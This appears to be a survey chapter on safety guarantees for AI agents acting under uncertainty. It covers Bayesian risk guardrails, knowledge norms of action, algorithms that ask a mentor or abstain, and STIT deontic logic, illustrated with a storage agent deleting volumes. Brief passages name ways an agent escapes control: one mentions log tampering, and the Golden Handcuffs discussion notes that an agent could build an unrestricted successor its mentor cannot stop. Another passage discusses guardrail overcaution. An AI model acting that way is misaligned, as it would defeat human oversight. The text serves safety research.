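Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to a committee. Each member has a theory that fits the data, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A vote can go wrong if the right member is in the minority. The highest risk that any member predicts, however, is always at least as high as the true risk. The agent can leave out theories that the evidence has made very improbable.

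Their main bound on an action's risk is the highest risk that any hypothesis in a selected set assigns to it. When the hypotheses are ranked from most to least probable at present, the set contains each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. For a small error probability δ, if α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every action at all times.

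This is because evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ, the probability the agent gives the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its starting value. As long as it stays above that level, it is greater than α, so the agent keeps the hypothesis.

In the example, suppose every hypothesis starts with a probability of at least 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Then α must be less than 0.005. If α is just below that, the agent keeps all three hypotheses. It must allow for a risk of 0.11, and it needs five silent checks before the risk under the worst hypothesis drops below 1%.

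The bound holds even if the data come from a changing process. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound. After enough data (they don't determine how much), the agent need only consider the single hypothesis for which probability times risk is highest. Both results assume that the true hypothesis is on the list from the start, so the calculation above gives no guarantee if the monitor in fact misses 80% of volumes in use.

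They tested the rules on an artificial task. An agent chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and an explosion ends the episode if the agent receives a reward above a certain threshold. A guardrail blocks every action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit C. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little, and explosions were frequent. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averages over all hypotheses, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

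The agent started with equal probabilities for 1,024 hypotheses, so with δ = 0.05 the theorem requires an α below 0.00005. The guardrail allows very little when α is that small. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems.

The experiment also shows how risks accumulate. When C was 0.1, many episodes ended in an explosion even with a guardrail that used the true probabilities, because 25 actions with a risk of 0.1 each lead to an explosion with probability 0.93.

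The data on harm pose another difficulty. The hypotheses "the log shows every lost volume" and "the log shows whatever somebody writes into it" fit the evidence equally well until the log first fails, so no amount of earlier data favours the first. The bound can still help, because for small α the agent probably keeps both hypotheses until then. If tampering with the log counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the agent can avoid the first instance of tampering.

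A real agent would have to learn such probabilities, and its estimates could be biased. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor trained to approximate the probabilities that follow from its data and prior. A guardrail uses the predictor to compare the log-odds of harm from acting and from abstaining, and blocks the action if its log-odds are too much higher. This comparison matters when abstaining is also risky, for example because the disk is filling up.

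Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even behind the guardrail. It relies on assumptions about training, in particular that no signal rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions, and on an argument that dangerous predictors are very rare among all possible ones. The guarantee is relative to what the data support. If the data wrongly suggest that the monitor is reliable, an honest predictor will repeat the error.

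### Whether only knowledge will do

Some philosophers hold that high probability is the wrong kind of ground for acting. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, argue that one should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if one knows it. They start from how people criticise each other. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe is negligent on the face of it, even if she was very confident and it turns out to be safe. A sous-chef told to take the cake out if it is done should not do so without knowing that it is done.

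Hawthorne and Stanley's best-known case is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. Someone offers you one cent for your ticket. You reason that you will lose, that a losing ticket is worth nothing, and that you should therefore take the cent. This reasoning is absurd, even though your probability of losing is 0.9999. Hawthorne and Stanley explain the absurdity by saying that you don't know you will lose.

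The case refutes a fixed threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, but not one derived from costs. Selling gains one cent if the ticket loses and forfeits $4,999.99 if it wins, so the threshold c/(b + c) is 0.999998, and a probability of 0.9999 is not enough.

Another version of the case is harder for the threshold view. Your ticket has an expected return of two dollars, and somebody offers you five for it. Selling is right, but Hawthorne and Stanley hold that "I will lose" is still a bad reason to sell. A cost calculation can determine what an agent should do, but not what it may treat as its reason.

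One objection to requiring knowledge is that people often have to act without it. Hawthorne and Stanley discuss a driver at a fork who thinks the restaurant is somewhat more likely to be on the left and has no way to find out. It is rational for the driver to go left. In a 2007 blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz concluded from such situations that knowledge can't be the norm of action, since all we can reasonably do is pick an option with a fairly high chance of success and fairly small drawbacks.

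Hawthorne and Stanley reply that the driver's reason is instead that the restaurant is *probably* on the left, which she does know. The distinction affects what people do, since someone who believes that rain is likely takes an umbrella on a walk, while someone who believes that it will rain stays at home.

In the formal model, the threshold requirement is also a knowledge rule. The agent's degree of belief depends only on its local state, so whenever the belief is at least 0.99, the agent knows that it is. "Delete only if the probability that the volume is idle is at least 0.99" is therefore equivalent to "delete only if you know that this probability is at least 0.99". The two views then disagree only about whether the agent must know that the volume is idle or that the probability of its being idle is at least 0.99.

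Knowing that a restaurant is probably on the left can be enough to act on, yet we criticise people for not knowing where it is. Hawthorne and Stanley explain this partly by saying that in ordinary life it is hard to get very close to certainty without knowledge, so someone who doesn't know usually has a probability well below 1. The storage agent can easily get very close to certainty without knowledge, by waiting for more independent checks. So this explanation gives no reason to hold the agent to the strict rule after ten silent checks.

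Other critics reject the principle itself. Littlejohn (2009), in *On Treating Something as a Reason for Action*, reports that many epistemologists wanted to replace knowledge with some form of justification. In *Must we act only on what we know?* (2009), he argues that one may treat something as a reason without knowing it to be true. Gao (2017), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, points out that scientists appropriately rely on theories they believe to be false, because the theories are close enough to the truth for their purposes. An engineer who treats the monitor's misses as independent may likewise be relying on an assumption they believe is false but close enough to the truth.

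Fantl and McGrath keep a link between knowledge and action but let the stakes affect what counts as known. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their book, *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, gives an example in which it is proper to rely on the bank being open on Saturday when little depends on it, but not when a great deal does. The threshold c/(b + c) also depends on the stakes, but the operator K doesn't. Hawthorne and Stanley object that Fantl and McGrath's earlier account reverses the explanation. They argue that waiting until Saturday is irrational because one doesn't know that the bank will be open, not the other way round.

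Whichever side is right about reasons, the sous-chef's case matters for writing instructions. "Delete the volume if it is idle" has the same form as the order in that case, and by the common practice that Hawthorne and Stanley describe, an agent should carry it out only if it knows that the volume is idle. An operator who would accept two silent checks as enough should state the required probability in the order.

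## Asking a mentor or abstaining when the situation is unfamiliar

The rules so far require a set of possible runs and, for degrees of belief, a prior probability. A learning agent in a new environment may have neither. Some researchers therefore leave knowledge out of the specification and give the agent a rule for when to ask a mentor for help. A mentor is a person or trusted policy that can show the agent what to do.

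### Earlier models

Li, Littman and Walsh's *Knows What It Knows* (2008) formalized the idea for settings where a learner's choices affect which examples it sees later. The learner must either answer accurately or admit that it doesn't know, and it sees the right answer only when it admits this. The number of times it can do so is limited.

Suppose the operator deletes a volume after k silent checks, and the agent knows only that k is between 1 and 8. The agent keeps a list of the values that fit every answer so far. After eight silent checks, deletion is right for every value on the list, so the agent deletes the volume. After three, deletion is right for some values and wrong for others, so it asks. The answer "leave it alone" rules out 1, 2 and 3. Every question removes at least one value, so the agent asks at most seven times. If we take the remaining values of k as the possibilities,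 the agent acts exactly when it knows the right action.

This works only if the true value is on the list. The ban on mistakes also means the agent may have to ask forever if the operator's limit concerns a continuous quantity, such as volume size, because an adversary can keep presenting sizes between the largest volume the operator has deleted and the smallest one the operator has kept.

The pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020 acts without waiting for certainty. It judges its plans by unfavourable models of the world and sometimes hands over to a mentor. Its safety guarantee is based on treating anything that has never happened as a possible disaster and letting the mentor do such things first. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that the agent eventually performs about as well as its mentor, but that the proof does not show how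 long this takes.

### Asking when no similar case is on record

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid using probabilities over models of the world because such probabilities are hard to compute in complex environments. Their agent acts for T rounds. In each round it observes an input, a list of n numbers describing the situation. It then either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the action the mentor shows it.

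The payoff of a round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe here is any harm that nobody can repair. The agent never sees these payoffs, since in reality one observes only whether a catastrophe occurred. The probability of getting through all the rounds is the product of the payoffs, so the agent's regret is

R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

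where xₜ is the input in round t, yₜ the agent's action, π the mentor's policy and μₜ the payoff function.

Plaut and colleagues want both the total expected regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor to approach 0 as the number of rounds, T, grows. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per round approach 0, which is too weak here because small risks add up over many rounds. The total risk can shrink as T grows because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful when there are more rounds.

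To learn anything about inputs on which it has not asked, the agent needs some link between inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: there is a number L such that, for all inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

If the agent does at x what the mentor would do at x′, the result differs from the mentor's result at x by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

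The agent also has a class of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and it gives each candidate a weight. If the class is infinite, the agent uses a finite approximation. A round then goes as follows.

1. With a small probability, the agent asks the mentor as a random check and lowers the weights of the policies that would have answered differently.
2. Otherwise it draws a policy at random according to the weights, and this policy proposes an action.
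3. The agent looks through its record for cases in which the mentor chose the same action, and finds the one closest to the present input.
4. If that case is further away than a limit r, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to the record. If not, it takes the proposed action.

Answers to random checks change the weights but do not go on the record.

### The rule applied to six volumes

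Let the input for a volume be its number of silent checks and its size in terabytes, and let r be 1. The mentor deletes small volumes after four or more silent checks and never deletes very large ones without speaking to their owners. The record starts empty, and there are no random checks.

| Volume | Silent checks | Size | Proposal | Distance to nearest case with that answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
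| 1 | 4 | 1 | delete | no such case | agent asks, mentor deletes |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | delete | 1 | agent deletes |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | leave alone | no such case | agent asks, mentor leaves it alone |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | delete | 3 | agent asks, mentor leaves it alone |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | delete | 1 | agent deletes |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | delete | 29.1 | agent asks, mentor leaves it alone |

Volume 3 is a recorded case only one step away from volume 4, but the mentor's answer for volume 3 does not support a deletion. The agent makes a mistake with volume 5, because the mentor would have waited for another check. Local generalization limits the added risk. If the monitor is the leaky one and four in five small volumes are idle, L = 0.05 is enough for one-terabyte volumes, so the mistake adds a risk of at most 0.05. The actual risk after three silent checks is about 0.00025.

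An observation's distance from familiar ones is an imperfect measure of the agent's ignorance. If the monitor is reliable, six silent checks establish that volume 6 is idle, so K idle holds, but the agent still asks because the volume's size is unusual. If the monitor broke down overnight and stays silent whatever happens, volume 2 looks just as it did before, so the agent deletes it, although the silence no longer indicates whether the volume is idle. In a model that includes the breakdown, K idle fails. K depends on all the situations that could have produced an observation, whereas the distance rule only compares observations.

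A mentor who has heard about the breakdown would help, but in the theory, the mentor's policy depends only on input that the agent also sees. In practice, people often ask for help because the other person has information they lack.

The unit of measurement matters too. If we measure size in gigabytes and keep r at 1, a volume of 1,005 gigabytes counts as unfamiliar after one of 1,000. The theory requires that some numerical description of the situation satisfies local generalization. The agent doesn't need to know that description, but it does need the distances between situations under it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a description that places spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm close together violates local generalization, and a better one would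 place them far apart. Plaut and colleagues compare needing exact distances to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

### What the rule guarantees

Local generalization alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the mentor's policy, any agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds has worst-case regret approaching 1. In the worst case, then, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

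The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so an answer in one section doesn't help in the others.

With 100 million rounds, a million sections, 10,000 questions and L = 1, the agent has to guess in at least 99% of the sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of only one in four million, but the agent takes about 50 million of them, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about e^(−12.5), or four in a million.

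The remedy is to restrict the class of candidate policies. The *VC dimension* d of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its policies can give every combination of answers. Rules of the form "delete after at least k silent checks" have d = 1, because none of them deletes a volume with two silent checks and spares one with five. Plaut and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds if d is finite and the inputs do not concentrate too much in any small region. If an adversary may choose the inputs freely, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

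With two possible actions, the expected regret is then at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T, and the number of questions is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · log T. For n = 1, these are T^(−1/3) and T^(5/6), ignoring the logarithms. The regret bound comes from multiplying the number of rounds in which the agent departs from the mentor's policy, which the random checks keep low, by the loss from each departure, which the distance rule limits to L·r.

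Counting the questions is harder because recorded cases can lie within r of each other. Volumes 3 and 4, for example, have the same answer and are only one step apart. The agent asked about volume 4 because of a wrong proposal, not because the nearest case was more than r away. The proof therefore has to count wrong proposals as well as the cases needed to cover the space.

Local generalization is also necessary. Suppose any departure from the mentor's policy is fatal, and the mentor takes a special action in one small section of the inputs and the same ordinary action everywhere else. An agent that rarely asks will probably never ask in the special section. If it always takes the ordinary action without asking, it fails as soon as an input falls in that section. If it tries the special action somewhere, it will almost certainly do so in the wrong place. The agent's regret approaches 1 even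 though this class of policies is simple and has finite VC dimension.

### Actions that change what comes next

In this model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and it faces the same inputs as the mentor. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to agents that must earn rewards in an environment where an action can lead to states they cannot come back from.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No agent can learn which is which without trying one. Some theories avoid this problem by comparing the agent only with what a better policy would do in the agent's own states. An agent stuck in the bad state then has no further regret, because all actions there are equally good. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent in the same state and compare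 the total rewards along their separate paths, so the stuck agent's regret grows with every round.

They show that the same rule works if the agent's total risk of catastrophe, in the earlier sense, is small enough. In each round, they treat any departure from the state the mentor's action would have led to as the catastrophe. If departures are very unlikely over the whole period, the agent passes through nearly the same states as the mentor and collects nearly the same reward. One departure can reduce the reward by at most one unit per round, so the regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in the earlier model.

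The agent never uses rewards to choose its actions, and the theorem guarantees only that its average reward approaches the mentor's. Kosoy (2019) gave a stronger guarantee, that the agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But that result assumes finitely many states and hypotheses, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states.

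They assume that the agent observes the complete state. This is a serious restriction for the storage agent, because it cannot observe whether a volume is idle, and this does not change between checks. Epistemic logic was designed for reasoning about hidden facts like this one.

#### How the bounds depend on dimension

In the 2025 theorem, the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question and the average regret per round both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

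| Numbers in the input (n) | Factor after a million rounds | Rounds until the factor is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² |

The number of recorded cases needed to cover the possible situations grows exponentially with how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Having a recorded case within distance 0.1 of every point between 0 and 1 takes about ten cases, but doing the same for ten such numbers at once takes on the order of ten billion. Under the theorem's bounds, an agent whose situation takes hundreds of numbers to describe could keep asking almost all the time. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent whose inputs cluster in a few regions should need fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a stock of recorded cases at the start. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly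 because finding a finite approximation of the policy class takes too much computation.

### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

A human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, therefore study an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain for a reward of 0. It can instead commit, which means following a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well for a typical input, which they place at the origin, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The agent sees the reward, with some noise, only when it commits.

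Their first negative result concerns agents that explore without regard to distance, as standard algorithms do when they try every option once. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − Ld, where d is the input's distance from the origin, and extreme inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Any agent that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret.

The other result shows that caution can't always help. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, and committing always earns 1 in the good case and 1 − LT in the bad case. The agent can't tell which case it is in until it commits. Committing in the bad case loses LT − 1 in a single round, while never committing in the good case forgoes T over the whole period. Whatever the agent does, its regret in one of the two cases grows in proportion to T, so its average regret never approaches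 0.

Their algorithm is for situations between these extremes. It draws a trusted region around the origin with radius ln T, which is about 14 for a million rounds, and divides the region into small cubes. Outside the region the agent always abstains. Inside each cube it commits until it has high confidence, based on the rewards there, that committing is harmful, and then always abstains there. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret approaches 0. However, the agent forgoes reward outside the region, and the algorithm has the same slowdown in high dimensions.

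Inside the trusted region, this rule is the reverse of "delete only if you know that the volume is idle". The agent acts unless it has good evidence that acting is harmful. It will lose some volumes, and the small radius only ensures that no single loss is ruinous. Liaw and Plaut point out that any given loss in their model becomes tolerable if T is large enough, so no error in the model is irreparable in every case. A designer who cannot accept the loss of even one volume would have to draw the region so that every deletion inside it is safe, which would require the knowledge that the agent was supposed to do without.

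### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen use expected reward instead of distance to detect unfamiliar situations. Their agent considers every computable model of its environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and plans to maximize expected reward, giving less weight to later rewards. The actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible that a future reward will be a large negative number, −L. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore risks losing much more than it could gain by trying something new.

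The agent hands over to a mentor in two cases. At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), it hands over to a randomly chosen mentor for a while to learn from what the mentor does. It also hands over whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, which works like a threshold on its belief that disaster lies ahead. The value is on the same scale as the rewards, so if the agent gives probability q to receiving −L from now on, its value is at most 1 − q(L + 1). For L = 999, q = 0.2% is enough to make it hand over.

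Novelty raises that belief because, in some of the models the agent considers, everything goes on as usual until a certain event E first happens, and the reward is −L from then on. Past experience can't refute these models, because E has not happened yet. If a short program can recognise E, such a model has enough weight to push the agent's expected value below the limit once E occurs, so the agent avoids actions that would bring E about.

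Let ℓ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(ℓ+C), where C is a constant, the planning part of the agent never triggers E before a mentor does. They also show that the agent learns to do nearly as well as its best mentor in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps.

The expected number of handovers due to low value is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w), where γ is the agent's discount factor per step and w is the initial weight of the true environment. For L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^(−100), that is about seven million. Each additional bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the L required for protection, and so doubles the bound. The number of handovers, though finite, could therefore be very large for a catastrophe that is hard to describe.

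No computer can run this agent exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve anything that no mentor could. And it could build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop that successor.

### Mentors who err, tire or answer late

All the guarantees that involve a mentor are relative to that mentor. If the mentor would almost certainly cause a catastrophe sooner or later, a regret near 0 does not make the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps not use such an agent if they can't find a mentor who is almost always safe.

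They also assume that the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input. An occasional mistake breaks this assumption. If the mentor mistakenly approves deleting volume 1, the case stays on the record and counts in favour of deleting every volume within one step of it. Random checks may later reduce the weight of the policies that propose such deletions, but they don't remove the case.

The guarantee in Golden Handcuffs can still hold after an event E has occurred a few times, if L is larger than the minimum for E. If L is a hundred times that minimum, the agent's planner can't cause any of the first nine occurrences of E, even if mentors cause some of them.

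The models also leave out the burden of answering. Plaut and colleagues treat the number of questions and the regret as separate goals, because it's unclear how to weigh one against the other. Asking a question doesn't add to the regret, and the models assume the mentor's hundredth answer is as good as the first. But the agent asks most often at the start, when its record is nearly empty, and an operator who gets a request for every second volume may begin to approve them without looking. The theory also assumes that the agent follows the rule, so whether language-model agents ask at the right moments has to be tested separately.

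Finally, the mentor always answers before the agent has to act. The storage agent can leave a volume alone while it waits for an answer, which uses only disk space. A surgical robot in the middle of an operation may have no harmless way to wait.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the mentor with a conservative policy that is prepared in advance from recorded data or a simulator and is always available. Before each action, the paper's algorithm, SOOPER, makes a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the conservative policy from then on. If this estimate plus the cost so far reaches a fixed budget, the conservative policy acts instead. The switch therefore happens while the conservative policy can still keep the total cost within the budget.

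Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. The proof assumes that the conservative policy meets the budget in every model that the agent initially considers plausible.

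## Obligation and acting knowingly in logics of agency

An agent breaks the rule "delete only if you know that the volume is idle" if it destroys a volume in use, whether the leaky monitor has made one silent check or has just reported the volume in use. Most people would judge the agent more harshly in the second case, because it knew what it was doing. Some philosophers and logicians therefore start instead from what an agent ought to do given its information and what it knowingly does. They mostly work in STIT logic, named after "seeing to it that".

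### Choices as sets of histories

STIT logic represents time as a tree that branches towards the future. A history is a complete path through the tree, like a run. A moment is a point in the tree and can lie on many histories, unlike the moments (r, t) of an interpreted system, each of which belongs to a single run. The counterpart of (r, t) is a situation, a pair m/h of a moment m and a history h through it.

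*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) discusses a game that the philosopher John Horty devised. Beta places a coin on the table, heads up or tails up, and hides it. Alpha then bets on heads, bets on tails or refrains. The game tree has six histories, h1 to h6, and three moments at which an agent chooses.

| Moment | Who chooses | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| m1, the start | Beta | heads up {h1, h2, h3}; tails up {h4, h5, h6} |
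| m2, the coin is heads up | Alpha | bet heads {h1}; bet tails {h2}; refrain {h3} |
| m3, the coin is tails up | Alpha | bet heads {h4}; bet tails {h5}; refrain {h6} |

A choice is thus a set of histories. An agent's choice confines the future to the histories in that set but does not determine which of them comes about. The choices open to an agent at a moment partition the histories through it, so each history belongs to exactly one choice. Histories that separate only after that moment must belong to the same choice. If several agents choose at the same moment, every combination of their choices must be possible.

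Agent α *sees to it that φ* at m/h, written [α]φ, if φ holds at m/h′ for every history h′ in the same choice as h. At m1/h1, Beta sees to it that the coin will be heads up. Beta doesn't see to it that Alpha will win, because Alpha loses on h2. At m2/h1, Alpha sees to it that it wins.

Two more operators range over all the histories through a moment. The formula □φ means that φ holds on every one, so φ is settled, and ◇φ means that φ holds on at least one. ◇[α]φ therefore means that α can guarantee φ.

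### Doing something knowingly

The definition of K stays the same, except that situations replace the moments of runs. Since a situation includes the choice the agent is making, Alpha can know its own bet in the model without knowing which side of the coin is up. Alpha then can't tell m2/h1 from m3/h4 (betting heads), m2/h2 from m3/h5 (betting tails), or m2/h3 from m3/h6 (refraining).

Agent α *knowingly* sees to it that φ if K_α [α]φ holds. At m2/h1, Alpha sees to it that it wins, but not knowingly, because the same bet loses at m3/h4. Alpha does knowingly see to it that it gambles.

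The same distinction applies to ability. Someone who has to pick the queen of diamonds from a face-down deck can pick it, so ◇[α]φ holds. But they don't know which card it is, so ◇K_α [α]φ fails.

### Horty's account of duty

Horty assigns each history a numerical value. One choice is at least as good as another if every history in it is worth at least as much as every history in the other. A choice is dominated if some other choice is at least as good and the reverse does not hold. Agent α ought to see to it that φ if φ holds on every history of every undominated choice. If other agents choose at the same moment, Horty compares α's choices separately for each combination of the others' choices.

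This works well for an agent that can see the coin, but in Horty's puzzles the agent, Alpha, can't. A correct bet always pays €10 and a wrong one pays nothing. The three puzzles differ only in how much Alpha gets for not betting.

- *Refraining pays €5.* If the coin is heads up, betting heads dominates the other choices, so Alpha ought to bet heads. If it is tails up, Alpha ought to bet tails. Either way it ought to gamble, and since this holds at both moments, Alpha knows that it ought to gamble. But a blind bet may pay nothing, and refraining would secure €5.
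- *Refraining pays €10.* Alpha should surely refrain, since it then gets the full prize without any risk. But if the coin is heads up, betting heads pays €10 too, so refraining isn't the only undominated choice and Alpha has no duty to refrain.
- *Refraining pays nothing.* Alpha ought to win at both moments, and it knows this. It doesn't know which bet wins, so this is a duty it cannot knowingly carry out.

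The storage agent with the leaky monitor has the same difficulty. It ought to delete the volume if the volume is idle and leave it alone otherwise, but after a silent check it can't tell which duty it has.

### Action types

Horty and Pacuit's repair treats betting heads at m2 and betting heads at m3 as two performances of one *action type*. Under their new operator, an agent knowingly sees to it that φ if the action type it performs would guarantee φ at every moment the agent can't tell apart from the present one. Horty then bases duties on what action types guarantee, which gives the intuitive verdict in all three puzzles.

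Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept these verdicts but object to the models. Horty and Pacuit relate whole moments rather than situations, so in the basic sense of K an agent never knows which action it is performing. Their models also require moments that an agent can't tell apart to offer the same action types, and stating this condition in the logic takes infinitely many axioms.

A third objection is that action types can rule out ignorance as an excuse, because agents always know which type of action they are performing. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*, imagine somebody who switches on the fail-safe of one of two bomb detonators without knowing which is which. If switching on one fail-safe is a different type of action from switching on the other, that person could not plead ignorance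 of what they did.

In *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (2018), Broersen and Ramírez Abarca proposed avoiding action types. *Doing without action types* (2021) supports this approach for ability by presenting a standard STIT logic with knowledge that can simulate the analyses of ability that rely on action types.

### Objective and subjective oughts

The proposal without types keeps Horty's ought, now called *objective*, and adds a *subjective* one. The following procedure determines what α subjectively ought to do.

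1. For each choice α has now, find its counterparts at all the moments that α can't tell apart from the present one. The counterpart at m3 of betting heads at m2 is betting heads, because Alpha can't tell h1 from h4.
2. Count one choice as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every one of these moments.
3. Discard the dominated choices. Agent α subjectively ought to see to it that φ if all the remaining choices and their counterparts guarantee φ.

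When refraining pays €5, no choice dominates another. Betting heads is better than refraining if the coin is heads up and worse if it is tails up, so Alpha has no subjective duty to gamble or to refrain. When refraining pays €10, it dominates both bets and Alpha ought to refrain. When it pays nothing, each bet dominates refraining. Alpha then ought to gamble, but it has no subjective duty to win, because neither bet guarantees that. (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list refraining as undominated in this last game, which doesn't follow from their definition. The conclusion about winning is the same.)

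The models must satisfy two conditions. The own action condition is that agents know no more than their own choice guarantees, and the uniformity condition is that moments an agent can't tell apart offer it matching choices. It follows that an agent knows its subjective duties and can knowingly fulfil them. Objective and subjective duties don't imply each other.

The subjective ought is surprisingly permissive for the storage agent. The payoffs are still 1 for deleting an idle volume, −99 for deleting one in use and 0 for leaving a volume alone. With the leaky monitor, the agent can't rule out either case after a silent check, so neither choice dominates. It therefore has no subjective duty to leave the volume alone, even before the first check. Dominance doesn't depend on how likely the cases are, so an action that is uniquely best in some possible case is never dominated.

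The knowledge rule reappears if we also set the value of deleting an idle volume to 0, as in the game where refraining earns the full prize. Leaving the volume alone then dominates deletion as long as the agent can't rule out that the volume is in use. Once the agent knows the volume is idle, both choices are equally good and the agent may delete it. In this sense, an agent that has nothing to gain from deleting has a subjective duty to delete only if it knows the volume is idle.

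### Oughts based on expected utility

Probabilities can rank choices that don't dominate each other. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) defines a third ought, by which an agent has to bring about whatever every choice with the highest expected value guarantees.

Their example comes from the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetic is deadly if the patient has eaten in the past eight hours. The patient has had a full meal, but the chart is wrong, and the doctor is 90% sure the patient's stomach is empty. Giving the anaesthetic is worth 1 if the stomach is empty and −1 if it isn't, and withholding it is worth 0. The doctor gives it and the patient dies.

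- Objectively, she ought to have withheld it, because the patient had eaten.
- Subjectively, she had no duty either way, because neither choice dominates.
- By her beliefs, she ought to have given it, because the expected value was 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen consider the last verdict, together with her ignorance of the meal, a good reason to excuse her. But by the threshold derived from harms and benefits, she ought to have withheld the anaesthetic if a death counts for more than nine times as much as the benefit.

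For the coin games, suppose Alpha is 80% sure that the coin is heads up. The three oughts then compare as follows.

| Refraining pays | Objective ought | Subjective ought | Ought by expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | bet on the side that is up | no duty to gamble or to refrain | bet heads |
| €10 | either refrain or bet correctly | refrain | refrain |
| nothing | bet on the side that is up | gamble on either side | bet heads |

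The ought based on expected value can also conflict with the subjective ought. In a variant of the doctor's case, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it 1 if the stomach is empty, and both are worth 0 otherwise, so giving it dominates. But the definition allows the doctor's belief about the patient to depend on her own choice. If she is 10% sure of an empty stomach when she gives the anaesthetic and 90% sure when she withholds it, the expected values are 0.2 and 0.9, and she ought to withhold it. This is odd, since her choice can't change what the patient has eaten. A designer can avoid such results by requiring that the agent's probabilities for past facts be the same whatever it chooses.

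### Knowledge before, during and after a choice

How we judge an agent's action depends partly on when the agent knows something. Game theorists distinguish what a player knows before choosing (*ex ante*), after choosing but before learning the others' choices (*ex interim*), and after everyone has acted (*ex post*). In their paper on information disclosure, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen express these three kinds of knowledge, as well as know-how, in a STIT logic where an action takes effect at the next moment.

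In their example, Luther and Benji must each cut a wire on a separate bomb at the same time. The right wire is red if their colleague Ethan has activated that bomb's fail-safe and green if he hasn't. If he has activated neither fail-safe, both bombs explode whatever they do. Ethan has activated only the fail-safe on Benji's bomb. Luther cuts the red wire and his bomb explodes. In one version, Luther does not know what Ethan did. In the other, he secretly knows and is working for the terrorists.

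In the formulas below, X means "at the next moment", Y means "at the previous moment", and [all] means "the agents together see to it that".

| Kind of knowledge | Formula | Uninformed Luther | Informed Luther |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the choice | □K□Xφ | doesn't know that only Benji's fail-safe is active | knows it |
| during the choice | K[α]Xφ | doesn't know that his cut will set off his bomb | knows it |
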